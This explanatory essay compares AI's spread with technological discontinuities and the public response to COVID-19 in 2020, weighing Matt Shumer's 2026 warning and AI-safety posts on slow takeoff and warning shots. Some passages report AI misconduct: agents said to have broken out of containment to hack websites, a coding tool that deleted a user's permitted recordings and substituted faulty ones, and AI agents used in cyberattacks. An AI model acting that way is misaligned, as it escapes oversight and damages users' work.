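Several of the other jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could compete. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles are an even clearer case, because an unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace notes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

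AI could enter some kinds of work in the same way. If the translation firm's AI system was already far faster and cheaper than people, acceptable translations became far faster and cheaper on the day the system met the customer's 90% rule.

The search offers little evidence that a technical jump brings a social one. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. But AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in syphilis deaths after penicillin, or in image-recognition errors after AlexNet, the 2012 program that mattered far more than the Paris Gun and persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks.

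It is hard to tell from this sample how often such jumps happen. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large, clear jump, but AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats that figure as a loose upper limit. Averaged over the trends, such jumps occurred about once per thousand years.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It counts 12 of them, or 24%, as having gone through a big discontinuity. By its rough guess, about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a typical technology a roughly 10% chance of such a discontinuity at some point in its history. The post raises this to about 30% for AI, without a formal method. One person made these judgements, mostly from reading encyclopaedia articles.

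A commenter on the post doubts that such counts matter much, because with enough data and hindsight one can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus. The commenter suggests asking whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to make decisions, such as the Japanese or the Aztecs when they saw large European ships. This is a good objection to using the counts to forecast disruption, but they are still useful for the narrower question of whether tests of AI are likely to show a leap.

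### How the choice of cases decides the answer

The economist David Ricardo misjudged the effects of machinery by generalising from cotton spinning. Between the early eighteenth century and about 1795, machines cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours to 300, but displaced spinners could find work as weavers. Many economists concluded that machinery would always be this painless, and in 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machines did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later, after the weavers' wages had collapsed, he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' protests probably influenced him.

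A reference class is a group of past cases used to predict a new one. Hanson groups AI with steam, electricity and personal computers, and in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* he adds that the economists who expected the internet to take decades were basically right. Someone who groups AI with nuclear weapons and long-range missiles will expect a shock. Both choices are selective, because a list of general-purpose technologies includes only those that eventually changed the economy, and a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out the many years without one.

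Like electricity, AI can be used in most industries, and many must reorganise to benefit fully. It can take over a task in a single day, as the mechanical switch did, or improve for years before it undercuts a trade, as the power loom did. Like remote work, it could spread very quickly if a rule or habit changed, because it runs on computers that people already own.

Unlike earlier technologies, AI may not only help firms reorganise but also learn the jobs that displaced workers move into, as if the mechanical switch had learned a secretary's job after replacing telephone operators. But AI can also make mistakes that are hard to notice, unlike a loom, which gives cautious employers a reason to wait.

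Even people who agree on the best comparison can disagree about when to start counting. Electricity supplied half of the power in American factories about 38 years after the first power stations opened. Counting 38 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2060, while counting from the 1986 paper that popularised the standard method of training neural networks gives 2024. David and Wright warned against this kind of calculation in 1999, when people were using the history of electricity to predict the future of computers. They argued that the history could show it was too early to be disappointed, but not how fast computers would spread, because that depended on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made.

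## How awareness of COVID-19 spread in early 2020

The timing of such decisions depends partly on when firms and governments notice that something has changed. In early 2020 most people noticed the coronavirus late and then changed their behaviour within days. Investors, the public and governments reacted at different times, and many of those who saw the pandemic coming misjudged how everyone else would respond.

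### From the first warnings to the lockdowns

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Scientists identify the new coronavirus |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency |
| 12 February | The Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies reaches a record |
| 19 February | The broader S&P 500 index reaches a record |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
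| 15 March | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, advises against gatherings of 50 or more |
| 16 March | President Trump advises against gatherings of ten or more, and the British government asks people to avoid non-essential contact |
| 19 March | California becomes the first US state to order a statewide lockdown |
| 23 March | The S&P 500 reaches its lowest point, and the British government orders a lockdown |

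Share prices kept rising to new records for almost three weeks after the WHO declared an emergency. The Dow peaked on 12 February (SIFMA, *The 2020 Market Madness*, 2020) and the S&P 500 on 19 February (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *29 Days Later*, 2020). The S&P 500 then lost nearly 34% by 23 March, which Fortune (2020) calls the quickest bear market (a long, deep fall in share prices) on record. It took just over a month to reach the bottom, compared with an average of 19.6 months.

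Professional forecasters saw the threat no earlier than investors did. According to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), on 20 February a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, saw only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, but the actual number was higher than 200,000. Readers pointed out that some epidemiologists had been right well before that forecast, and the blog's author, Scott Alexander, passed on their objection in *Open Thread 152*.

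Governments acted last, at least in ordering people to stay at home. Nearly all other states followed California within two or three weeks, but the rules varied a lot. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* gives the examples of Utah, where the statewide lockdown was voluntary, and Arkansas, which had none.

### How fast the public reacted

Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, surveyed 1,591 Americans between 11 and 16 March and questioned 375 of them twice, about five days apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated their own risk of infection at 43 on average. Over the five days, this estimate rose and people became much less willing to attend events.

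Their willingness to attend events fell about twice as much as their perceived risk rose, relative to how much each change varied between people. The second round took place on 15 and 16 March, just as the CDC and the president were advising against gatherings, so some people may have been following advice without feeling much more worried.

Most people thought they were less likely to catch the virus than the average person in their neighbourhood, state or country, which is called optimism bias. People who saw a high risk of infection washed their hands and stayed at home more, but expecting a severe illness made no clear difference. A group of 135 people, about 8% of the sample, had hardly changed their behaviour. They tended to feel that the pandemic had not affected them personally, and they rarely searched for information about it.

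The sample was young, with a median age of 30, and nearly two thirds were students, so the averages may not hold for the whole country. Answers still changed strikingly fast, although the virus spread faster. *Know your epidemic, know your response* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2020) reports that new American infections were more than doubling every three days that week. At that rate, daily infections would have more than tripled between the survey's two rounds.

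Movement data show that people behaved as they had told the researchers. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone records to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60% from the start of March to the week of 12 April, and much of the fall came before most stay-at-home orders were in force.

Goolsbee and Syverson found that stay-at-home orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits to businesses. They compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island, for example, had an order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. Visits collapsed on both sides of such borders. A simple comparison of places with and without an order suggests that the orders cut visits by about half, but it includes the effect of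 fear, because governments issued the orders when the spread of the virus was also frightening people into staying at home.

The rest of the data is also consistent with fear of infection. Visits fell further in counties with more deaths, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When some places lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

"Voluntary" here, however, includes people whose employer had sent them home to work and people whose concert had been cancelled. The method also misses any effect that an order had on both sides of a border. If the Illinois order convinced people in Davenport that the virus was dangerous, they too would have stayed at home, and the comparison would not count that as an effect of the order. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study that attributes 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though they note that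 the study could not rule out an earlier start to the fall. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* cites research that supports Goolsbee and Syverson, which found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between American states that had closed their schools and states that had not.

The finding also doesn't mean lockdowns were useless, as Syverson points out in a Chicago Booth article. People who stay home to protect themselves have less reason to consider the strangers they might infect.

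In the United States, investors reacted to COVID-19 about three weeks before most of the public, and much of the public reacted before the law required it. If infections double every three days, they grow 128-fold in three weeks.

### Exponential growth bias

Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 infections and doubles every three days. After 15 days there have been 3,200 infections. After 30 days the total has doubled ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024 to about 100,000, and half of those infections occurred in the last three days. At this rate, a country with a thousandth of its neighbour's infections is only a month behind.

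People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when they can see the figures, a mistake known as exponential growth bias. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria measured it in 1975 by asking people to continue a series of numbers. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the 1975 finding that people continued the series exponentially, but with far too small a growth factor. If the true series grew by a factor of e^b at each step, their answers grew by a factor of about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2.

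The table applies this to the outbreak, with β set to 0.2. It also shows the forecast of someone who sees 100 new infections in the first three days and expects another 100 every three days.

| Day | Actual infections | Straight-line forecast | Forecast with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 115 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 | 200 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 | 400 |

By March 2020 people were better at estimating exponential growth, but still not good at it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment with 459 Swiss students on 25 and 26 March. The students read about an outbreak of 974 cases and estimated the number after 30 days. Some were told that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer was about a million. The median answer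 was 15,000 for students given the percentage and 256,000 for those given the doubling time, which correspond to a β of about 0.4 and 0.8.

Other students estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer of 30 days was exactly right. A warning that hospitals will be full in a month may therefore be easier to grasp than a warning about the number of patients.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested whether the bias affected people's views on policy. In the first experiment, Americans guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They were therefore wrong about how fast the outbreak was growing, not just how large it was.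 Conservatives made this mistake more than liberals did.

In the second experiment, some participants first read a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. In the third, everyone knew the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead, but some participants did so in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who made a single estimate. Participants who read the reminder or worked in steps also supported social distancing more.

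The evidence for that last effect is moderate. If the help had made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 2% of the time in each experiment. The researchers measured what people supported, not what they did. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* reports a similar effect in Germany.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people still greatly underestimated exponential growth even after news of the epidemic had made them well aware of the problem. They did better with graphs on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line.

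The bias can't fully explain why people reacted late, since any trader could have avoided it by using a spreadsheet. Reported cases were also a poor guide to infections. In the United States, they rose from a few dozen to 200,000 during March, about twelve doublings, but part of that rise came from more testing.

### What the early alarmists got right

On 27 February the blogger Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke* (Putanumonit, 2020), which urged readers to stock up on food, soap and medicine and to decide in advance what would make them stay at home. He thought many people were waiting for social approval before they prepared. He had sold a tenth of his shares soon after 17 February, and he estimated that a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes would cost $100. A commenter replied that basic preparation was obviously correct, but that Falkovich was very likely to look foolish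 in six months.

The warning was right about the main point and came two weeks before the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, so he did not look foolish. Alexander recommended the warning to his readers on 2 March, in Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020). He added that they probably didn't need to store water or buy a generator, because water and electricity had kept running in Wuhan, where the outbreak began.

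The death rate was less certain. Falkovich wrote that the virus was 20 times as deadly as flu, based on WHO death rates of 2% and 0.1%. Commenters objected that the count missed many mild cases. One cited the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, where 706 people had caught the virus and 6 had died by then, a rate of 0.85%. That was still more than eight times the rate for flu, though some patients had not yet recovered and the number of deaths soon rose.

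Investors who saw the danger early also had to judge when it would pass. Fortune reports that the S&P 500 returned to a record high on 18 August, helped by enormous support from the Federal Reserve and Congress. Someone who sold in mid-February and waited until then to buy back would have gained nothing, despite being right about the pandemic.

### Forecasts that underrated the reaction

Many people who were right about the virus were wrong about the response to it. Sammy Martin collected examples in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), a forum post from a few months later. On 1 March the computer engineer Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. On 19 March Robin Hanson seemed to expect that most governments would fail to suppress the virus unless they copied much more than the superficial features of China's policy.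 Two months later, countries including Germany and New Zealand had suppressed it with milder measures than China's.

Specialists also underestimated how willing people would be to stay home. The public health researcher Tara Kirk Sell said she had not had much faith that Americans could be kept at home. According to Martin, behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough, which was one reason the government delayed it. Compliance turned out to be higher than expected. Martin's account is second-hand, and it doesn't show how much sooner the government would have acted on different advice.

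Martin concludes that people and governments react to immediate danger more strongly than many of the forecasters expected, even when they have planned badly. He describes a control system that works like a thermostat: people stay at home when cases rise, which slows the spread, then relax when cases fall, which speeds it up again. This would explain why the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, stayed close to 1 in places with little central planning, such as the United States. An outbreak grows when the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. European lockdowns brought it down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's brought it down to 0.4. Goolsbee and Syverson found that customers stayed away from shops in areas where more people were dying, which supports this explanation.

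Part of the error in the death forecasts came instead from early data, which suggested that 10% to 20% of patients would need hospital care. Most of them would have died if hospitals had been full. Dai's range implies that 5% to 20% of infected people would die. A later estimate put the share needing hospital care at 4.4%. But the early data can't explain why people also overestimated how many would catch the virus, or doubted that governments would impose lockdowns.

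Martin looked for forecasts that had been too gloomy, and many of his examples come from one online community, so they can't show how common the mistake was. He also quotes a blog post whose author correctly argued that any modern population would accept draconian measures before it let its health system collapse. The later waves were worse than people seemed to expect in mid-2020. The WHO eventually estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, a terrible number but less than a tenth of the low end of Dai's range.

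A forecaster who corrects for exponential growth bias can easily make the mistake of assuming that growth will continue at the same rate. Extending a three-day doubling time for 30 days gives the right answer only if nobody changes their behaviour in that time, but rising case numbers give people a reason to change it.

### Acting on a small chance of disaster

Alexander argues that the main failure of early 2020 was not one of prediction. He thinks the scale of the pandemic was hard to foresee in mid-February, since both investors and the best forecasters missed it. He writes that shares began to plummet only in mid-March, but this overstates how long investors took. Falkovich was already reporting a 7% fall in the last week of February, though even then the virus had been spreading for well over a month.

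Alexander thinks journalists and officials went wrong by waiting for proof and treating an unlikely disaster as one that would not happen. He writes that if experts had put the risk at 10%, the headline should have been a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people. The forecaster Liptay similarly told UnHerd that governments should prepare for the 95% outcome, one so bad that there is only a 5% chance of anything worse, rather than the 50% outcome.

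Whether a 10% chance of a pandemic justifies a precaution depends on how much the precaution costs and how much it would save. Suppose a pandemic would cost a country $1 trillion. A $1 billion stockpile of masks and tests that would reduce the loss by $50 billion is worth buying if the chance of a pandemic is above 2%. An early shutdown that costs $200 billion and would save $500 billion is worth it only if the chance is above 40%. Alexander believes social distancing would have been worthwhile at 10% or 20%, which would be true only if it were much cheaper or more effective than the shutdown in this example. Waiting for better information also gives the virus time to spread. If infections double every three days, a week's delay means five times as many infections.

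The superforecasters' 3% can't be used directly in such a calculation, because it was the chance of a certain number of cases within a month. A week later, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people. Anyone in February who asked only about the next month would have got a much more reassuring answer.

Alexander also argues that the people who sounded the alarm were no better at prediction than anyone else. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic, but she advised people to prepare because it might. Alexander compares this with his survey about freezing one's body after death in the hope of revival. Frequent users of a forum on probability, many of whom had paid for the procedure, gave it a 12% chance of working, while people with no interest in it gave it 15%. The forum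 users were more willing to act on a small chance. The survey illustrates his point well, but apart from Piper he gives little evidence of how likely the people who sounded the alarm thought a pandemic was, and some of them may have been better informed.

Readers objected that he was unfair to the experts and too generous to the outsiders, many of whom were right only in late February or early March, when parts of the media were also catching on. Others told him that the pandemic had been easy to predict, and some could prove they had done so. He answered in the open thread that opinions on any threat range from complacent to alarmist, so somebody will always turn out to be right. Their predictions are useful only if others can identify those people beforehand.

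When people prepare for every disaster that has a 10% chance of happening, about nine in ten of those disasters won't happen. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Alexander praises for her early warnings about the coronavirus, gave much the same warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection that there could be a million cases within months. There were about 30,000, perhaps partly because such warnings led people to act.

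## Whether AI resembles the pandemic

Six years later, Shumer (2026) warned in *Something Big Is Happening* that the gap between what the public believed about AI and what AI could do was enormous and dangerous. People had opened the essay more than 70 million times by the time Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, answered it in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. Many replies were about the essay's opening, which compares the present with February 2020.

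### Shumer's argument

Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, bases his argument on his own work. He no longer does the technical part himself. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to a finished program. He thinks AI is improving so fast that lawyers, accountants and doctors are about to go through what programmers have just been through, and he cites AI developers who expect this within one to five years. He thinks most people dismiss the idea partly because they judge AI by free versions that are over a year behind the paid ones. He therefore advises everyone to prepare now by paying $20 a month for a good model, practising with it for an hour a day, building up savings and being careful with new debt.

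His image of water that has risen unnoticed to one's chest describes people suddenly noticing a gradual change. That fits early 2020 quite well, since infections had been multiplying for weeks before most people paid attention. But in his opening the whole world changes "over the course of about three weeks", and he doesn't expect AI to change it that quickly. He grants that the effects will take time to spread through the economy, and that regulation, legal liability and the need to be physically present will protect some jobs for a while.

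### His forecast for 2026

Shumer wrote that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026. By early December there was a good deal of evidence for this in some fields. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic once AI agents broke out of containment to hack websites and AI solved the great mathematical problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) judged in September that both had happened, and complained that people kept choosing new signs to wait for.

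The forecast is too vague to be proved wrong, because Shumer wrote "could" and did not define massive disruption. If he meant that AI would be able to take over most office work, the evidence is mixed. None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in November met its standard for employees. In October, Berger found that AI had so far had very little average effect on the labour market, which is consistent with Shumer's view that the effects would come later.

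Shumer's essay also made a more precise claim, which has held up less well. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. On the office tasks in the MIT study, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so a model that succeeded 60% of the time would reach about 65% in six months. The steeper curve from METR's data, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three and a half months, gives about 72%. Either would be an improvement, but an employer would still have to check all of the model's work.

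### Whether programmers' experience will spread

Early news from Wuhan was a good guide to what would happen in Milan, because the virus affected people in both cities in much the same way. News about AI at software companies is a poorer guide to how it will affect hospitals and law firms, where a computer can't check most of the work.

Pavón objects that a founder who evaluates AI for a living is among the least typical users. Most workplaces have old software, compliance rules, union contracts and managers who keep changing their minds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that the essay describes even programming accurately. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he points out that Shumer gives no data on how often the finished apps contain errors, and cites a METR study in which programmers sometimes believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed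 them down. The journalist Kelsey Piper found an AI coding tool excellent on some days and maddening on others. It once deleted all the recordings of English sounds she had permission to use in an app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

Marcus concedes that something had changed and that the newest systems could do more without supervision. Programmers' work has changed a great deal since then, but their jobs have not disappeared, and developers' share of American employment rose in the year to October 2026. Even if everyone else is about to go through what programmers have, so far that has meant doing the job differently.

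### Doubling times

John Coogan, a host of the technology show TBPN, dislikes the comparison because the number of people infected followed a logistic curve, not an exponential one. In *AI Is Not Covid*, he expects AI to change society through a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks everywhere and time to adjust. Pavón similarly writes that exponential curves in technology are temporary.

Growth eventually ends, but it can do serious damage first. At the end of March 2020, the 200,000 reported American cases amounted to about 0.06% of the population. Even if the true number of infections was ten times as high, more than 99% of Americans had not been infected, yet daily life had already changed drastically. A limit on growth prevents damage only if it is below the level at which the damage starts. Likewise, AI can displace translators once it is good enough for their customers, even if it later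 stops improving.

The more important difference is speed. The table compares the growth of infections with the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Shumer cites a doubling time of four to seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly three and a half months in 2025 and describes a big but unreliably measured jump in early 2026. The last column shows the growth over two months if nothing slows it.

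| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Growth in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| American infections, mid-March 2020 | 3 days | 1 month | About a millionfold |
| Time horizon, slow end of Shumer's range | 7 months | 5 years 10 months | 22% |
| Time horizon, fast end of Shumer's range | 4 months | 3 years 4 months | 41% |
| Time horizon, Redwood's figure for 2025 | 3.5 months | 2 years 11 months | 49% |

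Someone who ignores AI for two months misses a modest improvement, while ignoring the virus for that long meant missing nearly the whole change. A doubling also matters less for AI. Twice as many infections eventually means about twice as many patients, but doubling a model's time horizon raises its success rate on a task from 50% to about 58%, according to METR's data, or 52% on the MIT tasks. Marcus adds that the benchmark covers only coding and uses a standard of 50% success, not 100%.

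However, governments also act more slowly on AI than they did on the virus. Britain locked down 53 days after the WHO declared an emergency, which was enough time for about 18 doublings at three days each. If a government needs three years to pass an AI law and set up an agency to enforce it, the time horizon will double nine times at four months each. Although AI's doubling time is forty times as long, the number of doublings before the government acts would fall only by about half.

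Shumer also expects the pace to increase, because OpenAI described its model GPT-5.3 Codex as "instrumental in creating itself". Pavón replies that programmers have used software to build software since the first compilers, and that the real issue is whether AI will cause a runaway loop or only large, steady gains. METR's later estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic makes the loop more plausible, but doesn't show that it has started.

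### Who is exposed, and what delays the effects

Anybody could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everybody. Coogan thinks AI will affect people much less evenly. A surgeon he knows may get a cheaper booking system, but patients will still want him to operate, and parents are not ready to leave their children with a robot. A reader of Coogan's column calls AI "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands or face to face have the least to fear. These were often the people who could not stay at home in 2020.

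Still, the occupations that AI affects in Korinek and colleagues' model employ 62% of American workers. If many of those workers lost their income, surgeons and builders would also lose business, since some people would postpone operations and fewer would order new kitchens.

Pavón's main objection is that the virus spread regardless of institutions, whereas AI reaches most people only after someone has bought it, a regulator has allowed it and an organisation has changed how it works. This is a good reason to expect jobs to change over years, and it is largely Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But it leaves out how much of the disruption in March 2020 came from people's reaction to the virus. Customers deserted shops before most governments ordered them to stay at home, and they could do so within days because they all feared the same thing at once. A shared belief about AI could also spread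 faster than the technology. Shumer mentions a week in early 2026 when frightened investors wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies. If employers all stopped hiring beginners, they could cause a similar shock before AI could do the beginners' work.

In a reply to Shumer in Fortune (2026), Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier argue that AI is a tool people direct, unlike an epidemic, which they have to wait out. They describe a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and find specialists, and a journalist who saves ten hours of routine work. They worry that comparing AI to a pandemic frightens legislators into restricting a useful technology, though they note that Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone.

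Their examples show that AI can help the person who uses it. They don't address the worry of a translator whose customer starts using AI, because the translator has no say in that decision. AI is like an infection in this one respect, because a person can suffer from what other people choose to do.

### Conflicts of interest and false alarms

Pavón points out that Shumer's company benefits if people believe they urgently need AI. In the essay, Shumer also invites readers to follow his account for advice on which model to use. Marcus adds that Shumer once made apparently exaggerated claims about his own model, and that the results did not replicate. The bloggers who warned about the coronavirus in February 2020 had nothing comparable to sell. Shumer's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people without a stake in AI companies, but not to assume that the forecast is false.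 Some of that evidence, such as the Japanese breach reports, comes from public bodies.

An alarm is not more likely to be true because people dismiss it. If the public ignores 80% of true alarms and 80% of false ones, an ignored alarm is as likely to be true as any other. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, geohot (2026), a programmer who is very enthusiastic about AI, rejects the claim that a window is closing and that people will fall hopelessly behind. He offers to bet everything he has that the world will not change overnight. Shumer wrote that the window "won't stay open long", so they disagree about the urgency. But if the change were spread over five years, geohot would win his bet and much of Shumer's forecast would still come true.

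False alarms are hard to count fairly because people prevent some disasters and then forget that the danger was real. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pandemic Ethics* (2020) gives the example of the year 2000 problem, which arose because many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Engineers did an enormous amount of work to fix the programs, but spy satellites still stopped working and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Many people now remember the problem as hype or a hoax, and someone who counts it as a false alarm will trust the next warning too little.

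Pavón thinks the modesty of Shumer's advice undermines his prediction, since an hour of practice a day seems laughably inadequate for the end of working life as people know it. That doesn't follow, because one person can do only so much about a pandemic or a labour market. In February 2020, Jacob Falkovich advised people to buy some dry food and soap, and he was right about the danger.

Cost is a better objection to the advice. An hour of practice a day for six months comes to about 180 hours, or $5,400 for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. Falkovich's month of supplies cost $100. If losing a job would cost that person $60,000 and practice would halve the loss, the practice pays off only when the chance of losing the job is above 18%. Extra savings are easier to justify because they are useful in any kind of trouble.

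### Whether a slow warning leads to action

AI safety researchers were comparing AI with the pandemic long before Shumer. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind considered what the pandemic implied for a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy over years before it far exceeds human abilities. Such a takeoff should give people time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, she argues that the pandemic offered all three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

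Governments had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but the new one behaved differently; for example, people without symptoms could spread it. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and prepare tests while the virus was spreading in China, but most did not use that time. In March, people were still calling the threat overblown. Krakovna finds it ironic that people who dismiss a danger seem prudent, while those who want to act early seem to be panicking. She concludes that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

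Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. He pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for the virus, but he expected them to have several years with AI. He also thought the basic reasons AI systems pursue the wrong goals would stay much the same as the systems improved, so researchers could study them early and prevent the failures, whereas governments cannot prevent every new disease this way. He admitted that his case was weaker in one respect, because AI might never cause the kind of crisis that makes governments decide quickly.

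In her replies to critics, Krakovna compares the reaction in early 2020 to a takeoff lasting months, and the preparation before 2020 to a slow takeoff. This distinction weakens Shah's argument about time, because governments had about seventeen years after SARS to stock masks and plan for tests, and many did less in those years than in the two months he praised.

Another commenter thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus mattered to nobody until it suddenly appeared. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Others answered that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning. Krakovna doubted that visible effects would make people agree about the risks of advanced AI. She expected that if every home had a robot, some people would worry more, while others would say that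 their own robot had never tried to take over the world. Aaronson's complaint in 2026 about people who keep moving the goalposts suggests that she was right about the second group.

Sammy Martin, who had collected the forecasts that underrated lockdowns, found some hope in how people reacted once they saw the danger. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* describes a reaction that was late, strong and hard to sustain after the immediate threat had passed. Whether such a reaction comes in time depends on how fast the danger grows. He thinks the same late measures would have worked perfectly if each patient had infected only 1.5 to 2 others, and would have been hopeless if each had infected eight. He imagines an AI crisis that builds over a couple of years while most people ignore the warnings. Attitudes then change for no obvious reason, and governments ban AI development just before the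 disaster or just after it is too late.

A commenter objected that people isolated themselves in 2020 because this protected them personally, and that other dangers may not have such a convenient remedy. This objection applies strongly to jobs. People who feared the virus stayed at home, which slowed its spread. But when people who fear for their jobs take Shumer's advice and start using AI, or firms that fear their competitors buy more of it, they speed up the change they are afraid of. The feedback that kept infections in check would therefore accelerate AI adoption, unless people responded by demanding laws against it.

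Politics could also prevent a united response. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Wei Dai predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that dangerous AI systems would easily find human allies. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post that looks back at the whole pandemic, predicts widespread misinformation about AI and a response that is neither excellent nor terrible. A reader objected that a middling response might not suffice if AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone.

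### Warning shots

A warning shot is a limited harmful event that reveals a larger danger before it arrives. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that such events would probably not change how governments treat AI. His evidence was that, after a pandemic that had killed millions, governments still funded gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease.

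Soares regarded this as the easier case. Only a few researchers wanted to do the work, and the government provided much of their funding and could stop. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to continue, and the case against them is more abstract. If governments could not solve the easier problem after a real pandemic, he saw little hope that they would solve the harder one.

Many readers disagreed. Some argued that governments can fail at one thing and succeed at another, and that they had acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in preparing for the Y2K computer bug. One British reader had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic. Others noted that reforms often take six to ten years, so two years of failure proved little, and that a frightening incident might persuade AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing.

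The United States changed its policy in 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson dates the dispute from 2011, when a researcher announced that he had made a form of bird flu that could spread through the air. In *Caring, the problem within*, Wain-Hobson says that progress took 13 years and came from "a most unexpected quarter", after a change of leadership at the National Institutes of Health. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not adopted a similar policy.

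The order is evidence against the claim that a warning shot changes nothing. But it falls well short of the international agreement Soares had in mind, and it came five years after the pandemic began. A quantity that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in that time. The pandemic was also an ambiguous warning about laboratories, because nobody has proved that the virus came from one. A disaster that AI had clearly caused might get a faster response.

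Practice may also help governments respond. In a later addendum, Krakovna wrote that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, though some banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home. Governments did better when the new danger closely resembled the previous one. By that reasoning, a series of AI-assisted break-ins would prepare a government for more break-ins, but not necessarily for mass unemployment.

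### Cyberattacks as the closer comparison

In autumn 2026 several people applied the comparison to cyberattacks alone. In *The internet's Wuhan moment*, Azhar (2026) wrote, "It is January 2020 all over again." He was referring to flaws such as PHP2Shell, which affects a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. According to the security firm Wiz, one researcher using AI found it in a week, a task that would once have taken a world-class team months. Microsoft reported that a Chinese group's AI agents made 2,900 login attempts a minute across more than 2,250 organisations and took over cloud accounts in under three hours. Azhar expects the attacks to worsen before they ease, and to leave the internet safer but less open.

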